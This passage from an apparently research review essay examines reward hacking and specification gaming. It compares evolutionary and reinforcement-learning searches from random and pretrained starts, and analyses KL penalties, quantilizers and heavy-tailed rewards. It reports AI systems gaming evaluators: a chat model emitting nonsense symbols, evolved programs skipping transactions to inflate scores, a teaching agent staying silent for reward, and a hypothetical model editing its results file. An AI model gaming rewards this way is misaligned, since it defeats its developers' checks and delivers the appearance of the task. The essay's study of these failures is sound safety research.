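| Mutation and selection | Sims's block creatures grew tall and gained speed by falling over, as Lehman and colleagues recount | A program evolved with a language model's edits got the top score by scheduling 3 of 300 transactions, as Oved and colleagues found |
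| Gradient from rewarded actions | Agents playing hide-and-seek rode on top of boxes to get past walls, as Dharna and colleagues recount | A chat model rewarded for brevity answered with nonsense symbols, as Qiu and colleagues found |

Each of the four cases used a different evaluator, so the table shows that exploits occur in every combination but can't show where they are most common.

### Similar exploits from random starts

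Sims scored his land creatures on their average speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like motion, but evolution produced tall, rigid bodies that toppled over, and some turned somersaults to keep moving. To stop this, he had to let each creature settle before measuring its speed. Lehman and colleagues describe similar trouble in Peter Krcah's later attempts to evolve jumping. Krcah first scored the greatest height of a creature's centre of gravity, and some tall, motionless creatures scored well. He then scored how far the lowest block rose from the ground. The search then produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole, which fell head first and swung their foot into the air. Some of them scored nearly ten times as high as the earlier jumpers.

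Ha let reinforcement learning shape bodies as well. In one experiment, a two-legged walker learned the lengths and widths of its leg parts together with the network that controlled them. It developed longer, thinner legs and hopped on them like springs. Ha wanted a body that suited the task, so this was a success. But Ha had limited every dimension to within 75% of its original value. All four leg parts shrank to the minimum width, and on a harder course with pits and obstacles, two of them came within about 1% of the maximum length. Sims's system allowed a much wider range of bodies, so the contrast between his towers and Ha's hopper may be due more to the limits than to the search method. The comparison is also a weak test of evolution against reinforcement learning, because Ha's algorithm closely resembles an evolution strategy.

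Another pair of examples involves robots that moved without using their feet. MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm, produced the six-legged robot that walked on its elbows. The algorithm looks for the fastest gait for every combination of how much each foot touches the ground. The researchers had assumed that the robot couldn't walk with all six feet off the ground, but it did so by flipping onto its back. Dharna and colleagues compare it with a simulated humanoid trained by Batra and colleagues. Humanoid simulations normally end a trial when the torso drops too low, but Batra's team removed that rule. The humanoid fell over and learned to slide on its hips with its feet off the ground.

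Dharna and colleagues take the resemblance as support for the view that reinforcement learning and evolution routinely find similar exploits. But the two experiments were also similar in design. Batra's algorithm combined gradients with a search for novelty, and like the other experiment, it explored every level of foot contact, including zero. Both teams were in effect asking for a gait that didn't use the feet, which makes it less surprising that both found one. The elbow walk was also a valid solution rather than an exploit.

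The hide-and-seek agents are a clearer example because they learned by reinforcement learning and plainly exploited their simulator. Baker and colleagues rewarded one team for staying hidden and the other for finding it. The first world had no edges, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. After the researchers enclosed the space, the hiders learned to barricade themselves in, and the seekers learned to climb over the walls on ramps. When the hiders locked the ramps, the seekers climbed from a locked ramp onto a box and surfed on it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders also learned to remove a ramp from the game by pushing it through the outer wall at a certain angle.

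Evolution had found much the same kinds of flaw. Cheney's soft robots sank into the ground and drifted along as the simulator corrected for this, so they too exploited the way a physics engine handles contact. In the video game NERO, players put up walls so that evolving robots would learn to go round them. The robots instead evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the game engine and carried them up the walls. Evolution and reinforcement learning have also exploited flawed scores in similar ways. An agent trained by reinforcement learning on the boat-racing game CoastRunners found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20% more than human players. The evolved Q*bert player likewise earned points repeatedly by luring enemies off the edge.

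The two methods plausibly agree because a randomly initialised network has no information about races or walls, so only the score shapes its behaviour, and gradient updates raise the score at least as readily as mutation does. Still, the pairs don't show that the rates are equal. The two collections share some editors, and anyone who looks for resemblances among dozens of stories will find some.

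### Mutating a language model's weights

The best evidence that the kind of search does matter comes from a model that started with human data. Qiu and colleagues trained a chat model with seven billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, to give shorter answers. They had a shortest correct answer for each question, such as "Red" for a request to name a primary colour. The reward was

R = −| length of the model's answer − length of the shortest correct answer |

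Correctness played no part in it, so any three characters would have scored as well as "Red".

Qiu and colleagues compared their evolution strategy with GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. GRPO sometimes hacked the reward by producing short strings of meaningless symbols when training had no penalty, or only a very small one, for moving away from the original model, as measured by KL divergence. Larger penalties prevented this. The evolution strategy had no such penalty and never hacked the reward, although its scores were about as high. Its answers also stayed closer to the original model's. The KL divergence averaged 0.27 and 0.81 for its two best settings and between 0.86 and 1.59 for GRPO's, even though the averages exclude the hacked runs.

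Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference between the methods. The first is that GRPO makes a random choice at every word, which gives it many chances to find a symbol that raises the reward, while the evolution strategy makes one random change to the weights and then lets the model write without further randomness. The second is that the evolution strategy improves the average score of many slightly different models, so it should pass over a trick that works only at one exact setting of the weights. Both ideas are plausible, but Qiu and colleagues say that they still lack direct evidence for their broader account of why the methods differ. The result also rests on one model, one reward and four runs per setting. Evolution strategies can still find exploits in other settings, since one found the Q*bert bug from a random start.

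*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) makes the result look less reassuring. The researchers used the same evolution strategy to train a smaller Qwen model on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. After 500 training steps, the model's weights had moved about a thousand times further from the original than they had under GRPO. GRPO left about 95% of the weights almost untouched, while the evolution strategy changed most of them. The model trained by evolution also lost earlier skills. It had nearly reached its best Countdown score after about 200 steps, but as training continued, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by roughly 10% from its peak. Accuracy under GRPO stayed steady.

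The two papers measured different distances from the original model, so their differing findings about which method stays closer to it may not conflict. Qiu and colleagues compared the models' answers to a set of test questions, while Abdi and colleagues compared the weights. Many of a model's billions of weights can change without much effect on one set of answers, but the damage may then appear on another task, as it did on HellaSwag. The experiments also used different models and training tasks.

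Abdi and colleagues' finding makes it risky to extrapolate from the conciseness result, but doesn't overturn it, because they didn't look for reward hacking. If a prior learned from human data keeps a model writing words instead of symbols, a method that slowly erodes that prior might protect against exploits in a short run and encourage them in a long one. Nobody has yet tested this by running the conciseness experiment for much longer.

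### Four ways to look for legal loopholes

A more direct test keeps the starting model and the evaluator fixed and changes only the search. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) does this with SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two of them were made by taking a real regulation that people had once exploited and removing the later amendments that closed the loopholes. A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, proposed strategies from the rules and the scoring rubric, with no instruction to look for loopholes. A second model predicted what each strategy would achieve and scored it. In an airline example, the traveller earned points for reaching a destination cheaply, and the model proposed buying a ticket to a more distant city and getting off at the connection.

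Liu and colleagues gave four methods the same number of attempts. Reinforcement learning updated the model's weights after each round. EvoPrompt, an evolutionary method, kept the weights fixed and had the model combine and mutate earlier strategies. Iterative prompting showed the unchanged model a growing list of closed loopholes. Best-of-N sampled all its strategies from the unchanged model in one pass. The table gives the share of known loopholes each method found and a language model's rating, from 1 to 4, of how feasible the strategies were under the real regulations.

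| Method | Real loopholes found | Feasibility | Planted loopholes, realistic setting | Planted loopholes, fictional setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 2.80 | 52% | 52% |
| EvoPrompt | 53% | 1.91 | 52% | 59% |
| Best-of-N | 54% | – | 44% | 61% |
| Iterative prompting | 43% | 2.78 | 46% | 51% |

Reinforcement learning did best on the real regulations, but plain sampling found almost nine-tenths as many loopholes. So the starting model could already find most of what reinforcement learning found fairly easily. It had probably read about many of these loopholes, because Liu and colleagues collected them from news reports, forums and policy documents. On the loopholes that the researchers had planted themselves, reinforcement learning tied with EvoPrompt in the realistic settings and did worse than both EvoPrompt and best-of-N in the fictional ones.

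The kind of search had a clearer effect on the quality of the strategies. EvoPrompt's strategies received the highest ratings for severity but much lower ones for feasibility, and Liu and colleagues attribute the low feasibility to invented institutional details. As the researchers kept adding new rules to block the strategies, those from reinforcement learning kept working much longer than EvoPrompt's, many of which failed at the same time.

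Changing the starting model made a difference of similar size. Liu and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning to four other pretrained models, all smaller, which found between 46% and 52% of the real loopholes. Even after training, each did worse than the original model had done by sampling alone. But all five models had learned from human text. A model with random weights couldn't have written a readable strategy, so it would have found nothing on this task under any of the four methods.

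SocioHack also helps to explain when it is useful to hold a model close to its starting point. A KL penalty prevented the nonsense symbols in the conciseness experiment, but in SocioHack, a similar penalty barely reduced the number of loopholes that reinforcement learning found in the three settings where Liu and colleagues tried it. A chat model almost never answers a question with meaningless symbols, so a penalty for unusual output discourages that exploit. But a chat model will readily suggest a cheap way to fly, so the penalty does little to discourage that suggestion.

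### Sampling against evolution

Similar doubts apply to systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, in which a language model edits programs and an evolutionary loop keeps the best. Their results might come mostly from the pretrained model. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested this on five optimization problems with three evolutionary strategies, running each combination 40 times for 200 steps. For comparison, they had the same model, gpt-5-mini, write 8,000 programs per problem from the task description alone.

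Earlier comparisons had usually given both sides the same number of programs. That favours evolution, because each evolutionary step sends the model an existing program and part of the search history, and so uses about six times as many tokens. Oved and colleagues gave both sides the same number of tokens and removed the programs that had cheated. Evolution then won by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations. It won by 23% to 28% in the other three, which all involved the Heilbronn problem of placing points in a triangle so that no three of them form a very small triangle.

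But the result depends on the model. When Oved and colleagues repeated the comparison on three of the problems with gemini-2.5-flash, evolution beat sampling by 30% on average. Their budgets also ran out when sampling had mostly levelled off but evolution was still improving, so a longer comparison might have favoured evolution more.

The programs they removed are more relevant here than the valid ones. One task was to order 300 database transactions, split into three workloads of 100, to finish as quickly as possible. The evaluator checked for repeated transactions but not for missing ones. The winning program scheduled one transaction from each workload and skipped the other 297, which gave it a score of 21,277, about five times the valid results. Another strategy's best program dropped about 45 transactions from one workload. Once such a program appeared, selection could spread it quickly.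 In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the score it produced.

The best of the 8,000 independent programs scored about 4,200 and did not cheat. The numbers are too small to show that evolution finds exploits that sampling misses. The 120 evolutionary runs on this task produced 24,000 programs in all, and three of the runs ended with a cheating program. If independent sampling found the exploit at a rate of three in 24,000, 8,000 attempts would still miss it more than a third of the time. With gemini-2.5-flash, none of the 118 winning programs that the researchers checked on this task had cheated.

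### Which difference matters more?

Nobody has tested both search methods (mutation and gradients) from both starting points (random and a language model) on a single evaluator, so any ranking of the two factors is a judgement. The evidence suggests that the starting point affects the kind of exploit more than the search method does. Searches from random starts found flaws in contact physics and repeatable sources of points, whether they used mutation or gradients. Searches that began with language models found airline tricks and schedules with missing transactions, which both mutation and gradients could reach. Differences between the tasks account for part of the contrast, but a random network couldn't have written the airline strategy.

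The kind of search seems to matter more for how often a model ends up with an exploit and how well the exploit works. Changing the method removed the nonsense symbols in the conciseness experiment, and in SocioHack it made the strategies more feasible and harder to block. These effects are large enough that a developer should care, but they are inconsistent. In one experiment the evolution strategy looked safer than reinforcement learning, but in another evolutionary prompting found about as many planted loopholes as reinforcement learning, or more.

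With the conciseness reward, both the starting point and the search method mattered. A network with random weights can produce only nonsense, so any search that raised its score, by mutation or by gradient, would teach it to write nonsense of the right length. Pretraining made "Red" a likely answer, and the training method and the size of the penalty then affected whether the model kept giving it. The random starts of the old evolutionary cases are therefore a better reason to set them aside than their use of mutation.

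## How does a learned prior change the odds of reaching an exploit?

If the starting point affects which exploits a search finds, a rough calculation can show by how much. The calculation uses three quantities: how likely the search is to propose the exploit before seeing any scores, how much more the exploit scores than an honest solution, and how strongly the search selects on the score. Learning from human data changes the first. Blind search also has an initial probability of proposing the exploit, which depends on the encoding and the mutation operator, the rule that makes the random changes.

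### The prior in a mutation operator

In Thompson's chip experiment, mutation flipped an average of 2.7 of the 1,800 bits in each string, so each bit had a 0.15% chance of flipping. An improvement that needs one particular bit to flip turns up about once in 670 mutated strings, and one that needs five particular bits to flip together turns up about once in 130 trillion. Moving a cell's function to the neighbouring cell can mean changing a dozen bits at once, so mutation alone will almost never do it, even though an engineer might think of it as a single step. Mutation often makes meaningless changes to one cell's wiring. Blind search therefore favours small, low-level changes, whether or not they make sense to a person.

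The encoding also adds a bias, because many different strings can produce the same behaviour. In *The arrival of the frequent*, Schaper and Louis (2014) studied this in two models of biological evolution. They define the frequency of a phenotype *p* as F_p = N_p / N_G, where N_G is the number of possible genotypes and N_p is the number that produce *p*. One model assigned phenotypes to genotypes at random, and the other computed the shapes that RNA molecules fold into. In both, the chance that a mutation produced a given phenotype was roughly proportional to its frequency, and a small minority of phenotypes accounted for most genotypes. In the RNA model, a common shape could take over the population even when a much fitter but rarer shape was potentially within reach.

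The light-seeking robots that evolved to spin instead of steering fit this pattern. A review, *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026), adds that encodings of this kind tend to have an exponential bias toward simple phenotypes, meaning those that take little information to specify. Another review, *From genotypes to organisms* (2020), makes the stronger claim that a population adapting to a new challenge will visit only very abundant phenotypes. These results come from biology and simplified models. An engineer's encoding will also have biases, but they may be quite different.

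A language model that writes mutations is a mutation operator with a different distribution over changes, so comparing blind search with a pretrained model means comparing two priors. The language model can make several related edits to a program in one step, as it did in the bug-fixing test.

### How many samples an exploit takes

Suppose a search draws candidates independently and each has probability *p* of being a certain exploit. All *n* candidates miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

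1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When *p* is small, this reaches one half at about n = 0.693/p, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2.

Suppose a language model writes the designs for the walking robot, with these invented numbers. The model writes a decent walker 10% of the time, so p_i = 0.1 for the intended solution. It writes a robot with the physics-breaking twitch once in a million attempts, so p_e = 10⁻⁶ for that exploit, and the team would need about 693,000 samples for an even chance of seeing the twitch at least once. The model might write a program that edits the results file more often, say once in a thousand attempts, because it has read a lot of code that writes to files. For that exploit, p_e = 10⁻³ and an even chance takes only 693 samples.

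If the team uses best-of-n sampling, which keeps only the highest-scoring program, an exploit that outscores walking needs to appear only once to be selected. A batch of 693 programs would contain about 69 that actually walk, but the team would still keep a single cheating program if it scored higher. The model's 100-to-1 bias toward walking delays the exploit's appearance but doesn't prevent its selection once it has appeared.

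Real reward models, which are trained to predict how good an answer is, fail more gradually. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) had three language models answer mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and a reward model chose the answer it scored highest from up to 1,024 candidates. As the number of candidates grew, accuracy typically rose and then fell, even though the reward kept rising. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) prove that for best-of-n and two related methods, the expected true reward has at most one peak as selection gets stronger. They propose stopping at the peak, but finding it requires some measurements of the true reward.

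Other remedies make selection more cautious. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots. The researchers chose randomly among 75 candidates, with a bias toward high scores, instead of always taking the top scorer. The better settings raised the rate of safe task completion by 8 or 9 percentage points from 43.8%, though the researchers call the method only a modest mitigation. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the scores of answers whose reward estimates are uncertain, which changes the evaluator but not the prior.

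The formula needs a correction for evolution, because selection changes *p* during the search. Suppose an exploit requires two changes, each with a probability of one in a thousand. If neither change raises the score alone, the search needs about a million trials to find both. If the first change raises the score, selection keeps it, and the search needs about a thousand trials for each change, or 2,000 in all. Layzell's radio evolved through rewarded steps like these.

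### Adding a penalty for leaving the prior

Reinforcement learning shifts the model's probabilities instead of only picking among its outputs. Developers often limit the shift with a KL penalty, so that training maximises

E_π[r] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the original model, π is the trained one, *r* is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best possible π. For each output *y*, set the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero:

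r(y) − β × (ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

The constant λ keeps the probabilities adding up to one. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Training thus multiplies each of the model's original probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Physicists have long known this form as the Boltzmann distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) remarks that language-model researchers largely rediscovered results that control theorists already had.

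Dividing the expression for an exploit by the one for the intended solution gives the odds between them:

odds = (p_e / p_i) × exp(Δr / β)

Δr is the extra reward the evaluator assigns to the exploit, regardless of its true value. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes this explicit by splitting the reward into a true part and a spurious part, both of which go into the exponential. In a simple example from the paper, training makes acceptable outputs rarer, even though the reward had looked like a good predictor of acceptability beforehand.

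If the twitching robot earns one more unit of reward than the walker, training multiplies its odds against the walker by exp(1/β). Those odds start at 10⁻⁶ to 0.1, or 1 to 100,000, so they become even at β = 1/ln(100,000), or about 0.087. The odds change sharply around this point. At β = 0.1 the trained model still produces four or five walkers for every twitching robot, but at β = 0.05 it produces almost 5,000 twitching robots for every walker. The edited results file starts at odds of 1 to 100 and reaches even odds at a much stronger penalty, β = 0.217.

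The prior affects the outcome only through its logarithm. A prior that makes an exploit ten times rarer offsets only 2.3β of extra reward, so at β = 0.1 a thousandfold reduction offsets about 0.7. A human prior can therefore protect well against an exploit that scores slightly better than honest work, but the protection weakens quickly as the exploit's advantage grows.

This formula describes the best policy, which training may never reach. A model can learn an exploit only if the exploit, or some rewarded step toward it, appears in training. If the twitch has a one-in-a-million chance per sample and training draws 100,000 samples from something close to the original model, there is a 90% chance that the twitch never appears. If it never appears, a weak penalty on it would do no harm.

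### The same exploits under a blind prior

We can also assume that random mutation writes the robot programs, in the same format. Changing a single number can make a motor twitch too fast, so we assume the twitching exploit has a probability of 10⁻³. Writing to the results file takes several correct pieces of code at once, so we assume 10⁻⁹ for that exploit. A decent walker needs well-coordinated legs, so we assume 10⁻⁵. The last column of the table shows the penalty strength below which an exploit worth one extra unit overtakes the walker. Evolutionary algorithms don't normally have such a penalty, but the calculation works for any prior.

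| Prior | Exploit | Probability per sample | Samples for an even chance | Overtakes walking when β is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Twitching leg | 10⁻⁶ | 693,000 | 0.087 |
| Human | Edited results file | 10⁻³ | 693 | 0.217 |
| Blind | Twitching leg | 10⁻³ | 693 | Ahead at any β |
| Blind | Edited results file | 10⁻⁹ | 693 million | 0.109 |

Blind search will probably find the twitch within a thousand samples and is very unlikely ever to edit the file. A learned prior reverses this ranking, so the language model is far more likely to edit the file than to find the twitch.

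With these numbers, about one candidate in a thousand is an exploit under either prior, but the language model writes 100 genuine walkers for every exploit, whereas random mutation produces 100 exploits for every walker. A team that looks at only ten designs is therefore much better off with the language model, but one that selects the best of several thousand will probably get an exploit either way, though of a different type. The real probabilities could easily make either prior better overall, and they can only be measured by comparing the two on real tasks, such as designing molecules or writing programs.

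### Quantilizers

Strong selection overrides the prior, so one response is to limit selection. Jessica Taylor proposed doing this with a *quantilizer*, in a paper for a 2016 workshop that her employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarised in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, keeping their relative probabilities. With *q* = 1, it imitates the base distribution. As *q* shrinks toward zero, it approaches an optimizer that picks the highest-scoring action the base distribution can produce.

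The method comes with a guarantee about costs that the score leaves out, and the proof is short. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, sets out the main step. Let D(a) be the base probability of action *a* and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction *q* and scales up what remains so that it adds up to one. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before:

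Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now let c(a) be a hidden cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

E_Q[c] ≤ E_D[c] / q

A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% of the base distribution has at most ten times that distribution's expected hidden harm, and one that picks from the top 1% has at most a hundred times. These limits hold even if the designers don't know what the hidden harms are.

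Taylor also proved that no other strategy can do better without more information. If a strategy made some action more than 1/q times as likely as before, all the hidden cost could fall on that action. Among the strategies that stay within the limit, the quantilizer gets the highest score because it raises the probability of the top-scoring actions as far as the limit allows. A KL penalty is looser because it limits an average over outputs, so a rare output can still become enormously more likely. Best-of-*n* sampling has a limit similar to the quantilizer's. An output can be chosen only if it is among the *n* samples, so its probability can increase by at most a factor of *n*.

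In the robot example, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% of the language model's designs would return an edit to the results file 10% of the time and a robot that really walks the rest of the time. The exploit rate would fall to 1% if it picked from the top 10%, and rise to 100% if it picked from the top 0.1%. If it picked from the top 1% of random mutations instead, it would also return an exploit 10% of the time, but it would return a decent walker only about once in a thousand tries, so a quantilizer's usefulness is limited by its base distribution.

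The guarantee also depends on several assumptions:

- The base distribution must have a low expected hidden cost. If people occasionally cause disasters, a quantilizer may cause them up to 1/q times as often.
- There must be a limit on how good the hidden effects can be. Carey shows that without one, the only strategy with any guarantee is plain imitation. Otherwise the base distribution could look acceptable because rare, enormous benefits offset its disasters, and the quantilizer might keep the disasters and discard the benefits.
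- The limit must cover the whole course of action. If a quantilizer chooses from the top 10% at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of choices can become ten billion times as likely as before. The institute's summary accordingly warns that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

Carey tested the idea on three games with flawed scores. Agents trained by reinforcement learning gamed the score in all three. In one, a one-legged hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and the agent leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers achieved better true performance than these agents, but a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, when it imitated the top 1% of demonstrations. On a pinball game, the only one to which the guarantee applied, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The experiments support limiting selection, but they give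 little reason to think that a quantilizer will do much better than imitating people.

### Scores with no ceiling

The robot calculation gave every exploit one extra unit of reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what happens when errors in the reward can be far larger. They treat the reward as an output's true value plus an error, and ask how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds a size *t* eventually falls more slowly than any exponential curve as *t* grows. Stock market returns are a standard example, while the bell curve has a light tail.

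The odds formula shows why the prior's tail matters. Suppose an exploit with extra reward *t* has a prior probability of about t⁻³. Its odds are then proportional to t⁻³ × exp(t/β), which eventually grows without limit as *t* increases, however large β is. With a light-tailed prior such as a bell curve, the odds are proportional to exp(−t²/2 + t/β), which peaks at t = 1/β and then falls because the most extreme exploits are too rare for their extra reward to compensate.

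Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the original model, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. To construct one, choose a very high threshold *t* and raise the probability of rewards above it to c/t. This adds at least about *c* to the average reward, because each of those rewards is larger than *t*. The cost in KL divergence is about

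(c / t) × ln( (c / t) / P(reward > t) )

If P(reward > t) = t⁻³, then taking c = 10 and t = 1,000,000 raises the average reward by at least 10 with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). If the tail falls like e⁻ᵗ, the same construction requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats, and raising t does not reduce it.

Kwa and colleagues call the result "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The reward can rise without limit while the true value stays no higher than the original model's. But they also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty can raise the expected true value without limit.

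They then tested two open reward models for heavy tails. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, although the results for one model on random strings of text were ambiguous. They also used an automated attack to search for text with an unusually high reward. A policy that produced the best text from this search 1% of the time would diverge from the original chat model by 13.35 nats but gain only 0.026 units of average reward. The original model was so unlikely to produce that text that the high reward could not make up for the divergence. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out heavier tails elsewhere.

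Light-tailed errors are not enough for safety, because they are probably not independent of true value. Gao and colleagues had found that heavy optimization against small reward models lowers true quality, and Kwa and colleagues think that dependence between error and value explains this. Features that wrongly raise a reward model's score may also make an answer worse.

A reward with an upper limit, such as the share of tests a program passes, rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but rewards in simulators and games often have no such limit. The Q*bert bug shows that an exploit's advantage can far exceed one unit, though it doesn't show that game scores are heavy-tailed. Developers can clip large rewards, but this may cause new errors. For example, Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to avoid huge losses.

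In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the KL penalty with a Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalizes making a rare output much more likely. Its strictest version depends only on the largest such increase, which is what a quantilizer limits. They prove that for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, a fixed Rényi limit keeps the expected reward finite. They also show that best-of-n sampling avoids the severe form of the problem, since the average reward grows only as a power of ln n.

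They tested this by training a chat model with 1.5 billion parameters on a reward whose tail they had made heavier, by raising its size to the sixth, eighth or tenth power. They used a larger reward model's scores as a proxy for true quality. These scores rose and then collapsed under the KL penalty, but typically rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties. The heavy tails were artificial, and Zhang and colleagues agree that common reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. The experiment shows that Rényi penalties work when the reward is heavy-tailed, but not how often developers will face such rewards. Theory for KL penalties is also incomplete for heavy tails. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves new guarantees for learning with a flawed reward model, but only for light-tailed noise.

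### What an imitator of people does not rule out

Quantilizers and KL penalties both keep a system close to a base distribution, which for language models is a learned approximation of human behaviour. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a system can stay close to this approximation and still depart from how people behave.

In the simplest case, people never take a certain action, but an imitator trained on limited data gives it a probability of 1%. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator but an infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes does something they would never do. Training is much better at making the imitator give enough probability to what people do than at removing probability from what they don't do.

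The main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, a form of Bayesian reasoning that considers every computable hypothesis about the person being imitated. Each hypothesis has a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits when written as a program. Every hypothesis has a longer variant that makes the same predictions until some event first happens, then predicts actions that earn nearly the maximum reward. No data from before the event can distinguish the two, so a variant that is 20 bits longer keeps at least 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth, of the original's weight. An agent that waits for the event and then pursues reward therefore diverges from the imitator by at most 20 × ln 2, or about 14 nats, over its whole lifetime.

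The extra length depends mainly on how much code it takes to describe the reward and the event. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. The result should worry developers if the highest-reward policies are also dangerous, which Cohen and colleagues argue is likely for very capable agents.

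They looked for a similar effect in a real model. An agent based on Mixtral, an open language model, played a teacher talking to a student played by the unmodified Mixtral. The agent earned reward when a separate program rated the student's replies as positive in tone. The researchers gave the agent a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

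The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, which added up over a long series of silent turns. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it at the start to establish the silence, and continuing the pattern then used almost none. With 10 nats, it managed this less consistently. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and rated the original model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and above the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

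Always producing an output with prior probability *p* uses ln(1/p) nats, so a budget of 10 nats is enough for any output with a probability above about 1 in 22,000. In the robot example, that is enough for editing the results file, which takes 6.9 nats, but not for the twitching leg, which takes 13.8. A budget of 20 nats is enough for either. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps silent like this, so the agent probably diverged more from real people than from the model imitating them.

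In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, silence was about as common as in shorter ones for the 10-nat agent and more common for the 20-nat agent. A low KL divergence per token can therefore be misleading, because an agent can diverge once to enter a strange pattern and then stay in it with little further divergence.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. Mixtral is not a Solomonoff inductor, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not confirm that high-reward policies tend to be simple. Silence is also a very simple exploit. An exploit that needs hundreds of precise, arbitrary choices would take a long program to describe, so a good imitator could make it very unlikely. A language model resembles the biological encodings in favouring whatever is simple to specify, but different things are simple for each. Mutation may easily change a single number in a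 robot's motor, while "say nothing" or "write the score yourself" is easy to express in a model of human text.

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitator rather than replacing KL divergence as the measure. An agent with a finite KL divergence from the imitator can never take an action to which the imitator gives a probability of zero. Their *pessimistic* imitator gives each action the lowest probability that it has under any still plausible hypothesis about the person being imitated. If the correct hypothesis is among them, any action the person would never take gets a probability of zero. The probabilities may add up to less than one, and the imitator uses the remainder to ask a person for help. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and Cohen and colleagues accept that theirs would give up some performance.

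## Given the same objective, do human priors keep search closer to the intended solution?

The robot calculation used invented probabilities, so it can't show which prior does better in practice. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers ran experiments on games, molecules, images and software in which the prior changed but the objective stayed the same, or nearly the same. The models were much weaker than current ones. In most of these experiments, a human prior brought the high-scoring solutions closer to what the designers wanted, often with little loss in score. But in software repair, where researchers checked the winning solutions by hand, most were still wrong.

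### A platform game without its usual cues

Dubey and colleagues' platform game has ladders, spikes, a pink enemy, a key and a door. A player wins by fetching the key and then reaching the door, but nobody told the players this. Besides the version that hid every visual cue, the researchers made others that hid or changed only some cues. They tested their curiosity-driven learning program on smaller versions of the game.

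| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths | Effect on the learning program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | – |
| Plain blocks in place of pictures of objects | 4.3 | 11.1 | None |
| Pictures with misleading meanings | 6.1 | 13.7 | – |
| Decoy blocks that hid which blocks were objects | 7.7 | 20.2 | None |
| Textures that hid where a player could stand or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 | None |
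| The same, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 | Nearly twice as many actions |
| All of these cues hidden | 20 | 40 | – |

People used the pictures to work out what the game rewarded. Nearly everyone reached the key before the door in the original, but only 42 of 120 players did when the pictures were replaced with plain blocks. A human prior can therefore help players guess what the designer wants before they earn any score, when the score does not yet provide any information about it.

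The guess helps only if the designer and the player share associations. The misleading version replaced the enemy and the spikes with coins and ice cream, and the ladders with fire. Players were slower in this version than with plain blocks, so a wrong prior was worse than no information about the objects.

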